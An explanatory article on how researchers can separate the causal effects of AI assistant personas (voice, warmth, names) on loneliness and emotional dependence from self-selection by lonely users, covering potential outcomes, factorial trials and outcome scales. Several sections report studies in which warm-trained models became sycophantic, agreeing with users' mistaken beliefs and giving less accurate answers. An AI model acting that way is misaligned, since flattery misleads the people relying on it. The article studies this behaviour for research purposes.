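# How to tell whether an AI assistant's persona affects loneliness and dependence or attracts vulnerable users

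## The causal question and why self-selection hides the answer

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Its developer chooses many of its traits, such as whether it speaks aloud, whether it has a name, how warm its tone is, and whether it remembers past conversations. Each of these designed traits is a persona feature, and together they make up the assistant's persona. Researchers and lawmakers have begun to ask whether some personas make people lonelier or foster emotional dependence, meaning a felt need for the assistant and distress at being without it. These personas may instead mostly attract people who were already lonely. The most plentiful records companies hold show who uses which persona and how much, and they usually fit both explanations.

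Suppose a developer offers one assistant in two forms, a warm spoken voice and plain text, and lets users choose. A survey then finds that voice users are lonelier than text users. The sample is large, so chance is not a serious explanation. The developer has to decide whether to withdraw the voice.

### How a loneliness gap can arise

The voice may be making people lonelier. Users could be spending evenings with a pleasant, always-available companion that they would otherwise have spent with friends. Some follow-up data fit this explanation. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) linked sustained use of the chatbot service Character.AI to lower wellbeing about 12 months later, but the people studied had chosen how much to use it.

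Loneliness may instead have come first and led people to the voice, which is reverse causation. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. On a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use social chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. On a single question about emotional isolation, however, increased use did predict increased loneliness. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory, and the results may well mean that causation runs in both directions. Experiments also support the idea that loneliness draws people towards humanlike things. According to *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, when psychologists induced loneliness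 in volunteers, the volunteers became more likely to attribute human characteristics to pets and devices.

The remaining explanation is confounding, in which a third factor drives both persona use and loneliness. Bereavement, for example, makes people lonely and may also lead them to seek a warm voice. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan et al., 2025) includes interviews with 18 users of companion chatbots, one of whom had lost a partner and picked a celebrity persona on Character.AI because its positive outlook resembled hers. Others began during spells of loneliness or remote work, and *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, Aalto University's summary of the same research, also mentions relationship breakdown. Eighteen interviews cannot establish how common such histories are, but they do show that the events that push people towards a persona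 can also raise their loneliness scores.

When users choose a persona, or how much to use it, reverse causation and confounding both make the groups under comparison differ from the start. This is self-selection, and it need not involve a deliberate decision to seek comfort. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that emotional use often grows out of ordinary tasks. For example, a worker asks for help with a tense email, complains about a colleague, and finds the reply soothing. The paper cites a nationally representative US survey in which around 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support. Lonely people were over-represented among them, but the habit was widespread across the population. A developer therefore cannot assume that selection is confined to dedicated companion apps. Users who never consciously chose a persona may still have drifted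 towards it for reasons connected with loneliness.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), a 21-day trial, found no relationship between participants' loneliness on the first day and how far they later attributed human qualities to their chatbot (a correlation of 0.03). A stronger desire to connect socially did predict it. The researchers gave participants the chatbot, so the trial has limited bearing on which persona they would have chosen. But the result suggests that the choice may depend on a trait that loneliness questionnaires don't measure. A developer who compared only users with equal loneliness scores could still be comparing people who differ in how much they want company.

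Differences at the start also tend to last. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, modelled participants' final loneliness from their prior characteristics. The coefficient on initial loneliness was 0.78 (standard error 0.02), so a participant who began one unit lonelier than another typically finished about 0.78 units lonelier. Two groups that differ when they pick their personas will probably still differ months later, even if the personas have no effect.

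### Potential outcomes and the two effects

Statisticians state the developer's question precisely using potential outcomes, which are the outcomes one person would have under each persona. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin later extended it to data without randomisation. Let Y(warm) be the loneliness score a user would report after, say, three months with the warm persona, and Y(plain) the score the same user would report after three months with the plain one. The effect of the warm persona on that user is Y(warm) − Y(plain). Nobody can observe this difference, because each user spends those three months with only one of the personas.

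What researchers can hope to learn is a mean of these differences over some group of people, and the choice of group matters. The average effect is the mean difference that the persona would make across all users studied. The effect on choosers is the mean difference it makes to the people who would choose it. With E for the mean, and a vertical bar for "among those who":

average effect = E[Y(warm) − Y(plain)]

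effect on choosers = E[Y(warm) − Y(plain) | chose warm]

Textbooks call these the average treatment effect and the average treatment effect on the treated. They are equal if the persona affects everyone alike. There is little reason to expect that here, since people who seek out warmth may respond to it differently from people who find it irritating.

The developer's survey yields neither quantity. It yields the mean loneliness of warm users under the warm persona, minus the mean loneliness of plain users under the plain persona:

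observed gap = E[Y(warm) | chose warm] − E[Y(plain) | chose plain]

The survey does not contain E[Y(plain) | chose warm], the loneliness that the warm users would have reported had they used the plain persona. We can split the gap into two parts by subtracting this figure and adding it back.

observed gap = {E[Y(warm) | chose warm] − E[Y(plain) | chose warm]} + {E[Y(plain) | chose warm] − E[Y(plain) | chose plain]}

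The part in the first pair of braces is the effect on choosers. The rest is the difference the two groups would have shown even if everyone had used the plain persona. *The Experimental Ideal*, a chapter of Angrist and Pischke's econometrics textbook, derives the same identity and calls the second part selection bias. The identity is arithmetic, so it holds whether people's choices reflect reverse causation, confounding or both.

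### One invented population

This example uses a small invented population. Each user has a loneliness score from 1 to 4, where 4 is the loneliest, and three users in ten prefer the warm persona.

| Users | Share | Score with warm persona | Score with plain persona | Effect of warm persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer warm | 30% | 2.60 | 2.50 | 0.10 |
| Prefer plain | 70% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
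| Everyone | 100% | 2.18 | 2.15 | 0.03 |

If everyone gets the persona they prefer, the developer sees only two of these numbers, 2.60 for the warm users and 2.00 for the plain users, a gap of 0.60. The 2.50 is missing from the developer's data because no one who prefers warmth is using the plain persona. Without that figure, the developer can't divide the gap into its two parts. The warm persona's effect on the people who chose it is 2.60 − 2.50 = 0.10, and the selection difference is 2.50 − 2.00 = 0.50, which is five-sixths of the gap and would exist even if everyone used the plain persona.

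The average effect is smaller still. Weighting each group's effect by its share of users gives 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.00 = 0.03. A developer who mistook the raw gap of 0.60 for an effect would overstate the harm to choosers sixfold and the average harm twentyfold. The gap exceeds the average effect by 0.57, of which 0.50 is the selection difference. The other 0.07 arises because the warm persona affects the people who chose it more than it would affect those who prefer the plain one. It equals the difference between the two groups' effects (0.10) multiplied by the share of users who prefer plain (0.7). A developer who knew exactly how lonely each group would be with the plain persona could remove the 0.50 but not the 0.07, and would arrive at 0.10 rather than 0.03.

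A survey ten times as large would estimate the 0.60 more precisely, but it would not change how much of that figure comes from selection. Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, points out that without randomisation the selection terms can be arbitrarily large, especially for unbounded outcomes. On a scale from 1 to 4 they cannot exceed three points, but that limit is thirty times the effects of interest, which are a tenth of a point.

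Randomisation removes the selection term. If a coin toss decides who gets the warm persona, the two groups have the same potential outcomes on average, whether or not anyone has measured the traits behind those outcomes. In the invented population, each arm would contain the same mixture of 30% and 70%. The warm arm would average 2.18 and the plain arm 2.15, a difference of 0.03, which is the average effect. To recover the 0.10 as well, researchers need information about who would have chosen which persona, which they can get by letting some participants choose.

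### Which effect bears on which decision

A developer deciding whether to make the assistant warm or plain for everyone needs the average effect. In the invented population, mean loneliness would be 0.03 higher if everyone had a warm assistant than if everyone had a plain one. Changing the default would have this effect only if users kept the new default. If they can switch back, those who keep the new setting are again a self-selected group, and the effect of the change will differ from that of a compulsory switch.

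Withdrawing the warm persona from the people who picked it is a different decision, and it depends on the persona's effect on them. Their mean score would fall from 2.60 to 2.50, and the other 70% would be unaffected. OpenAI faced a decision of this kind with GPT-4o, an older model that ChatGPT users could still select. When OpenAI (2026) announced the model's retirement, it said it had withdrawn the model once before, then restored it after some paying users asked for more time and said they preferred its conversational style and warmth. By January 2026, only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day. If the model had raised their loneliness by 0.10, the mean across all ChatGPT users would have moved by 0.0001, which is far too little for any survey to detect, so that mean would have been nearly useless for judging how the retirement affected the people who were still choosing the model.

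Some decisions depend on how a feature would affect people who do not have it yet. A company that wants to promote the warm persona to its plain-text users needs to know what the persona would do to them. In the invented population, it would have no effect on them. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) describes the effect on the untreated as the quantity for planning the expansion of a programme. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a public health programme that encourages mothers to breastfeed. A health authority can only decide whether to offer the programme, so it needs to know the effect of the offer, whereas a mother decides whether to attend and wants to know the effect of attending. A developer is mostly in the authority's position, because it chooses which features to offer and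 which are on by default, but users decide whether to use them.

These means may not describe a typical person's experience. An effect on choosers of 0.10 could mean that every chooser changed slightly or, much more worryingly, that one in ten moved a full point on a four-point scale while the rest did not change.

### When selection hides a harm or a benefit

In the invented population, selection exaggerated a small harm, but it can also hide one. Suppose the warm persona appealed mainly to sociable people, who would score 1.80 with the plain persona and 2.00 with the warm one, and that users of the plain persona still scored 2.00. A developer would find no difference between the personas, even though the warm one raised its users' loneliness by 0.20. Or suppose lonely people chose the warm persona and it helped them, lowering their score from 2.50 to 2.30. They would still be 0.30 lonelier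 than users of the plain persona, and a developer who withdrew the warm persona because of that gap would make them worse off.

The second pattern has a close parallel in medicine. Using a US health survey, Angrist and Pischke compare 7,774 people who had spent a night in hospital during the previous year with 90,049 who had not. On a scale from 1 (excellent health) to 5 (poor), the hospital group averaged 2.79 and the others 2.07, a difference far too large relative to its standard error to be due to chance. Almost nobody concludes that hospitals ruin people's health, because everyone knows that sick people go to them. Readers have no such common knowledge about who chooses a warm AI persona, so a headline saying that its users are lonelier sounds like evidence that the persona made them lonelier.

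Selection can also create the appearance of a benefit. Jones, Molitor and Reif (2020), in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, set up a programme of health screenings and fitness classes at the University of Illinois and randomly assigned 3,300 employees to be offered it and 1,534 not to be. Before the programme started, the employees who went on to take part were already spending $1,384 a year less on medical care than those who did not. When the researchers compared participants with non-participants, as most earlier studies had done, they found savings much like those in the earlier literature. The randomised comparison showed no significant effect on spending, and its 99% confidence interval excluded the estimate from the participant comparison. Staff turnover followed a similar pattern. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, reports from the study that 15.4% of non-participants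 left their jobs, against 7.2% of participants, while the randomised groups differed much less, at 12% without the offer and 10.8% with it. Statistical adjustment for a long list of employee characteristics did not remove the bias.

A software example is closer to the developer's situation. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) uses data on a Windows feature that Microsoft switched on for a random subset of one group of devices. Owners in a similar group could turn it on themselves. Only 4.5% of the second group had done so, and their devices had been used more heavily beforehand. In the randomised data, the feature cut the probability of the outcome it targeted by 43%. The best analysis of the opt-in data, which used machine learning and extensive device and usage records, put the reduction at 54%. For another outcome, a general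 measure of device performance, the same methods matched the randomised result.

So adjustment sometimes works, but an analyst with only the opt-in data could not have known for certain which of the two estimates to trust. Young and Dillon suspect that their records captured what drives general performance but missed something that drives the targeted outcome. Adjustment will probably work less well for personas. Grief, shyness and a recent divorce plausibly affect both which persona people choose and how lonely they are, and a company's usage logs rarely record them.

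### What each design must assume

Every research design that tries to separate effect from selection relies on assumptions to supply the missing 2.50. All of them share two assumptions. The first is that one user's persona does not change another user's loneliness, which could fail if a woman talks to her assistant every evening and her flatmate loses her company. The second, which Goetghebeur and colleagues call causal consistency, means in practice that receiving a persona has the same effect as choosing it. This could fail because someone who picked a voice may feel that it is theirs, while someone who had no say might dislike it.

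Beyond that, the approaches have different requirements. *Causal inference with observational data* (Hammerton and Munafò, 2021) sets out the key assumptions of several of them.

- Random assignment requires groups that are alike except for the persona, and that stay alike, so it suffers if lonelier users drop out of one arm more than the other.
- Preference trials, which let some participants choose and assign the rest at random, lean especially hard on consistency, because they combine results from people who chose a persona with results from people who were given it.
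- Encouragement designs randomise a nudge towards a persona. The nudge must change some people's choices, and it must affect wellbeing only by changing which persona people use.
- Natural experiments, such as a sudden product update, need an unaffected group that is comparable to the affected one. If the analyst compares changes over time, the two groups would have had to change by the same amount without the update.
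- Analysis of logs and surveys with statistical adjustment requires that someone has measured every relevant difference between the people who chose each persona, and measured it accurately.

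## Defining a persona feature precisely enough to test

Before using any of these designs, researchers have to define the persona feature. Causal consistency requires that "warm" name a single intervention, in addition to covering the difference between choosing a persona and being given one. A user who has the warm persona must report the score Y(warm), and there must be only one such score. Suppose one warm assistant offers reassurance while another also agrees with whatever the user believes. The same person might then have two different loneliness scores, both labelled Y(warm), and a study that mixed the two assistants would estimate an average that describes neither.

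Goetghebeur and colleagues use breastfeeding to illustrate the problem. Some mothers who start breastfeeding stop within weeks, some supplement with formula, and some use a bottle, so "starting breastfeeding" covers several treatments that may affect an infant's weight differently. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* warns that an analyst in this position is comparing different treatments under the same label. According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, however, versions of a treatment may differ as long as the differences do not meaningfully change its effect. Two warm assistants that greet people differently can probably count as one treatment, but probably not if only one of them ever contradicts the user.

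### What comes with a voice

Moving from text to speech changes the pace of a conversation, because a user can skim a written reply but has to wait for a spoken one. It also changes where people talk and who might overhear them. Developers often make replies meant for listening shorter and more casual, and the trial by MIT and OpenAI gave its voice assistants their own prompts about manner.

Any of these changes could affect the outcome. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a randomised trial in which people disclosed more about themselves in text than in speech, which the researchers attributed to the privacy of typing. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made a text chatbot seem human or not. Response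 speed came up in 22.5% of answers and warmth in fewer than 0.5%. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) report a field experiment with 11,000 Chinese truck drivers, in which the response rate was about 11% lower when a voice bot disclosed that it was a bot.

### What comes with warmth

The best evidence on warmth concerns its effects on the model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style while preserving its meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned (further trained) five models on the rewritten replies. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the rewriting instructions, which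 were to express empathy, offer reassurance and validate the user's feelings, in the style of someone speaking to a trusted friend.

The researchers put the same questions to each model before and after this training. On average, the warm versions were wrong 7.43 percentage points more often. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. Across all tasks, it was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. Warm models were also more sycophantic, meaning they went along with users' mistaken beliefs more often. When a question included such a belief, their error rate was 11 points higher than that of the original models.

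Several checks suggest that warmth was the cause. Four of the five warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the fifth, the smallest, scored lower on one test. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the 7.43 points only to 6.99. Three models trained on cold, concise rewrites of the same conversations did about as well as the original models or better. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the cold and warm rewrites may differ in more than warmth.

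The study matters for trials that measure loneliness, although it did not measure loneliness itself. The trained models gave different answers even though the training examples kept the facts fixed, so a trial that assigned people to either a warm model or its original would test warmth, agreement and accuracy together. Memory can cause the same problem. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that a stored profile of the user was associated with 45% more agreement from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% more from Claude Sonnet 4, but with no significant change in GPT 5.1.

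Researchers disagree about how far warmth and agreement have to go together. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked for warmth in a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) instead of training for it, the losses were smaller and less consistent. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that warmth itself causes the losses, and tests training that uses a warm tone only in domains where it suits the task. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that models represent praise and agreement with users' errors separately, and that researchers can increase or decrease either without affecting the other. Developers can therefore probably build a warm assistant that still disagrees with people, although they would have to check that each attempt had worked.

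### How little is known about names

A name can suggest a gender, a nationality or a human being at the other end. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) isolated the effect of gender in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*. They had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. Some partners were labelled as AI bots, and only the label told participants the bot's gender. Participants cooperated with 55.0% of bots labelled female, 48.5% of those labelled as having no gender and 40.3% of those labelled male. A trial that compares an assistant called Emma with a nameless one may therefore partly measure the effect of the assistant seeming female.

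Experiments that use names nearly always change other features too. Araujo (2018), in *Living up to the chatbot hype*, compared a customer service bot called Emma with one called ChatBotX. Emma also used informal language, and customers opened the chat with "hello" rather than "start". People felt more emotionally connected to the company after talking to Emma, but the name's contribution is unknown. The humanlike bot in *Ready for Take-off?*, a German experiment on travel vaccination advice, had a name and a picture, and it also greeted, thanked and praised people. Rüth, Eifler and Schneider (2026), in *Why should I use social chatbots?*, came closer to isolating the name by changing only the name and the avatar. Their 180 participants were slightly more willing to use the humanlike versions, but they had only read sample chats and hadn't talked to the bots.

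The largest experiment of this kind is the second one by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, with 2,400 people in six countries. Their humanlike design included the name Alex (or a local equivalent), a human emoji, an informal tone and variable response speed. They separately varied sociability by making the conversation warmer and more empathetic. On a five-point scale of how human the chatbot seemed, the design alone added 0.20 points, sociability alone 0.18, and the two together 0.39. The combination also led people to write more, but it did not change how much they entrusted to the chatbot in a game played for real stakes. Exploratory results differed by country. Brazilians became more inclined to see the humanlike chatbot as a friend, while Japanese participants became less inclined to when the design was used without the added sociability. A persona feature may therefore need to be defined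 and tested separately in each market.

None of these experiments changed only the assistant's name, and none measured loneliness or emotional dependence. A developer who wants to know whether naming an assistant makes people lonelier has almost no direct evidence.

### Factorial designs and how to read one

The usual remedy for a bundled treatment is a factorial design, which randomises each feature separately so that every combination occurs. Two features with two forms each give a 2 by 2 design with four groups. Suppose the warm persona in the previous section's invented population also agreed with users more than the plain one did. Giving everyone that persona raised mean loneliness from 2.15 to 2.18. A developer now builds the two missing combinations, a warm persona that agrees less and a plain one that agrees more, and randomly assigns users to all four.

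| Mean loneliness (1 to 4) | Balanced content | Agreeing content | Effect of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 2.15 | 2.16 | +0.01 |
| Warm tone | 2.10 | 2.18 | +0.08 |
| Effect of warmth | −0.05 | +0.02 | |

Warmth lowers loneliness by 0.05 when the content is balanced and raises it by 0.02 when the assistant agrees with everything. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

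interaction = (2.18 − 2.16) − (2.10 − 2.15) = 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07

The interaction means that agreement makes the effect of warmth worse by 0.07 and, equivalently, that warmth makes the effect of agreement worse by the same amount. The original difference between 2.18 and 2.15 is the sum of the effects of warmth alone (−0.05), agreement alone (+0.01) and the interaction (+0.07). A developer who had tested only warmth and agreement together would have seen loneliness rise by 0.03 and might have removed the warmth, even though the least lonely group had a warm assistant that did not simply agree.

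Researchers often report a main effect, the effect of one feature averaged over the forms of the other. Here the main effect of warmth is −0.015, the mean of −0.05 and +0.02, which is not the effect of warmth in either kind of assistant. When the features interact, the two separate effects are the ones to read.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, assigned 224 people to discuss self-driving cars with an assistant that was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and that either adapted its opinions to the user's or kept presenting both sides. On a seven-point scale of how authentic the assistant seemed, adapting lowered the complimentary assistant's score from 4.03 to 3.55 but raised the neutral one's from 3.71 to 4.09. The difference between these two effects (the interaction) is −0.86, and their reported standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly −1.7 to −0.1. Averaged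 over tone, adapting made almost no difference, so researchers who ignored tone could have concluded that users don't care whether an assistant adapts its opinions to theirs.

In a 2 by 2 design with equal groups, detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size, because the interaction's standard error is twice as large. If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, a trial would need about 9,200 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the example's interaction of 0.07 at the usual 5% level, although adjusting for participants' loneliness at the start would reduce that number.

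### Checking that only the intended feature changed

A factorial design works only if researchers vary each factor without changing the others. They can hold the content fixed and vary the manner, as Sun and Wang did by giving all four assistants the same information about self-driving cars and telling them to rely on nothing else. They can also hold the manner fixed and vary the content. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the non-sycophantic assistant had instructions to treat the user as in the wrong while staying polite, respectful and empathic. Without the instructions about tone, the comparison would have confounded disagreement with coldness.

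A manipulation check then tests whether people noticed the difference. It can fail, as in *Electronic Brainstorming With a Chatbot Partner*, where adding social cues to the chatbot did not significantly increase participants' sense of social presence. A check can also pass on weak evidence. In Sun and Wang's pretest, people rated the complimentary assistant 5.22 and the neutral one 4.52 for qualities such as warmth and friendliness, but in the main experiment the same prompts produced ratings of 4.97 and 4.81. Sun and Wang report this second gap as statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with their standard errors, and 0.16 points is a small difference on a seven-point scale in any case. If such a trial found no effect of tone on loneliness, tone might be harmless, or users might barely have noticed it.

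Checks should also cover the features that were supposed to stay the same. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) scores conversations separately for agreement and for flattery, and a persona trial could score its transcripts separately for warmth, agreement and length. Researchers can run some of these checks before recruiting anyone. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) put 4,950 opinionated prompts to models playing 275 personas and scored each reply 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement. If a developer's warm and neutral assistants score differently on a test like this, changing the tone has also changed how much the assistant agrees with users.

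The size of the change matters too. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, prompted a chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth. Going from minimal to medium made it seem about one point more human on a seven-point scale. Going from medium to maximal added 0.29 points, which could have been chance. Participants gave these ratings after very short chats, and loneliness over months might respond differently. Still, a trial that compared only medium with maximal warmth could easily find no difference and lead people to conclude that warmth has no effect. Three levels are safer than two, and one of them should be the assistant's ordinary manner, because most commercial assistants are already fairly friendly. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) includes an unprompted baseline to test whether users approve of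 more sycophancy than a model shows by default.

Users may also change an assistant's persona by asking. Someone assigned a warm assistant can tell it to stop gushing, and someone with a plain one can ask it to be a friend. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* told its assistants not to let users change the assistants' instructions, but those conversations lasted only eight rounds. A trial that runs for months needs a test beforehand. In that test, scripted users repeatedly ask for a different tone or name, and raters who don't know the assigned persona try to identify it from replies late in the conversation. If they can't, the groups' assistants will become more alike during the trial, and any effect will look smaller than it is. Locking the persona prevents this, but if the product lets users change the tone, a locked version is a different treatment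 from the one they will get.

### When to test the bundle

Sometimes the whole bundle of features is the right thing to test. A developer choosing between the current assistant and a finished replacement needs to know how the replacement as a whole will affect users. A two-group trial measures that overall effect, including any interactions between features, and needs far fewer people than a full factorial design, which has 32 groups for five features. Some features are also hard to separate without building an assistant no one would release. Sun and Wang concede that their neutral assistant was also more formal, which they kept partly because commercial assistants tend to combine neutrality with formality.

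Researchers who test a bundle of features still have to keep it consistent, which means recording the model version, prompt, voice and memory settings and keeping them fixed for the length of the trial. The result then applies only to that bundle. It does not show which part to change if loneliness rises, and it is little evidence about another company's "warm" assistant or a law that would restrict only humanlike names. A developer who suspects one component can add a third group that gets the new assistant without it. For example, comparing the full bundle with a version that does not simply agree with users shows what effect the agreement has when combined with the other features.

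## Measuring loneliness, dependence and wellbeing

A trial of a persona feature needs to define its outcomes as carefully as the feature itself, because a persona can improve one part of a user's life while worsening another. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an early report on the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, found that participants ended the trial slightly less lonely but socialising less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year may explain both changes. Even so, if the researchers had measured only one of these outcomes, they would have reported only an improvement or only a decline.

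### Six outcomes and their scales

| Outcome | Common short scale | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA, 3 or 8 items | How often do you feel left out? |
| Social contact | Lubben, 6 items | How many friends do you see or hear from at least once a month? |
| Wellbeing | WHO-5, 5 items | I have felt cheerful and in good spirits |
| Depression and anxiety | PHQ and GAD short forms, 2 items each | How often have you felt down, depressed or hopeless? |
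| Emotional dependence | Affective Dependence Scale, adapted to chatbots | I always need AI chatbots to be available |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | I become fully absorbed when using the chatbot |

People with plenty of company can still feel lonely. On the three-item UCLA scale, respondents report how often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated, from 1 (hardly ever) to 3 (often). Scores correlate at 0.82 with those on the original 20-item scale, according to *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults*. The eight-item version in *The neurocognitive impact of loneliness and social networks on social adaptation* includes "People are around me but not with me", a feeling that a count of social contacts would miss. The Lubben scale counts the relatives and friends whom a person hears from, confides in and could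 call on for help.

The WHO-5 covers the previous two weeks and is scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores indicating greater wellbeing. *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being* gives 10 points as the threshold for a clinically relevant change. The scale overlaps heavily with measures of depression. *Supportive Text Messaging and Peer Support for Patients* cites a correlation of −0.73 between the WHO-5 and the PHQ-9, a longer depression questionnaire.

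Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found a similar overlap. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to assistants that ranged from cold and formal to warm and "relationship-seeking", and had them talk to the assistant every weekday for four weeks. In participants' answers before the trial, depression, anxiety and wellbeing largely varied together, while loneliness and social contact mostly formed a second cluster. The two clusters correlated at only 0.39. A trial can therefore use either the WHO-5 or the depression items instead of both, but neither can replace a loneliness scale.

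Emotional dependence also differs from problematic use. One person may feel unable to cope without ten minutes of comfort from an assistant each night, while another loses whole evenings to it without feeling attached. Dependence can be practical too. The questionnaire in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) covers feeling less confident about decisions without the assistant, as well as feeling less alone with it.

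In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25. The 74 who considered themselves dependent on AI scored, as a group, on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale. They mostly described using AI for schoolwork, decisions and saving time, and only five used chatbots for companionship. Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales don't match people's experience of dependence. But the low scores may instead reflect practical dependence, since someone who needs a chatbot only for writing essays should score low on a scale of emotional dependence. A persona trial that needs to detect both kinds of dependence has to measure them separately.

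### Mood and lasting state, liking and wanting

An assistant can improve users' mood after each conversation without improving their wellbeing over a month, so measuring mood alone can make it seem more beneficial than it is. Kirk and colleagues measured mood immediately before and after conversations, and gave participants longer questionnaires at the start and end of the trial. Warm assistants improved mood by 2.53 points more than cold ones on a 100-point scale, but this advantage shrank over the four weeks. They had no detectable effect on lasting emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10).

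Addiction researchers make a related distinction between liking, the pleasure people take in something, and wanting, the drive to have more of it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes without enjoying them anymore. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how likeable and engaging the assistant was. They measured wanting by asking each week how much participants agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week."

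Participants rated warm assistants 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Over the same period, their sadness at the end of the week rose, and it rose faster with the warm assistants. Much of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect an ordinary reaction to an ending. Sadness is also only an indirect measure of wanting. Still, the result is a good reason to measure wanting as well as engagement, since a single satisfaction score after four weeks would have shown the warm assistants losing their appeal but not the growing attachment.

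### How measurements can bias the comparison

Many people give the lowest possible answers on these scales, which statisticians call a floor effect. After a week of use, participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, on scales that start at 1. Even among the young adults who told Milton and colleagues they were dependent, the median response to a statement about being unable to bear losing access was 1, "strongly disagree". If one persona reduced dependence, a trial could miss the effect because most users' scores would have no room to fall.

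Floor effects can also mislead researchers about who benefits. *Increased prevalence of loneliness and associated risk factors during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of older Canadians, reports that the least lonely four-fifths of respondents scored 3 or 4 on a UCLA scale that runs from 3 to 9. A persona that made everyone slightly less lonely would show its effect mainly in the remaining fifth, so it might seem to help only lonely people. Milder questionnaire statements and finer scales help. Kirk and colleagues used sliders from 0 to 100, and their measures of attachment averaged more than 40.

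Warmth may also change how people answer. Psychologists have long found that people are polite to computers, and users may be reluctant to criticise an assistant that has been kind to them. Politeness could raise a warm persona's scores for attachment while lowering its scores for problematic use. Kirk and colleagues found that an assistant's manner affected ratings even on a question with a known answer. Among participants whose assistants had no memory of earlier conversations, those with warm assistants rated personalisation 13.2 points higher. These participants may have been sincere in their ratings.

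Items that don't mention the assistant, such as those on the UCLA scale, are less prone to this problem. Researchers can also collect answers outside the chat and include reversed statements, which catch people who agree with everything. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) includes a statement that losing contact with the AI would cause no distress. Researchers can also check behaviour, such as whether participants spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the assistant.

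Dependence scales also make little sense to people who don't use an assistant. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had Character.AI users rate statements such as "I would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available," which someone who has never used one can't sensibly rate. If researchers give every non-user the lowest score, almost any use will appear to increase dependence. A trial that includes a group without a chatbot should therefore compare that group with the others on loneliness, contact and wellbeing, and compare dependence only between personas.

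The same limitation makes it hard to measure dependence at the start. The MIT and OpenAI trial took its first readings of dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, when the assigned personas could already have affected them (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). In the trial, each extra point of dependence at the first reading predicted 0.76 extra points at the end. If a voice raised dependence by 0.10 points in the first week and by 0.15 in total by week four, an analysis that adjusted for the first reading would estimate the voice's effect as 0.15 − 0.76 × 0.10, or about 0.07, which is about half the true figure.

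Finally, a trial that measures many outcomes is more likely to find a significant result by chance. If two personas have identical effects and researchers test all six outcomes in the table at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, assuming the outcomes are independent. The simplest remedy is to name one primary outcome before the trial starts. Another is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Milton and colleagues computed 80 correlations, so each needed a p-value below about 0.0006.

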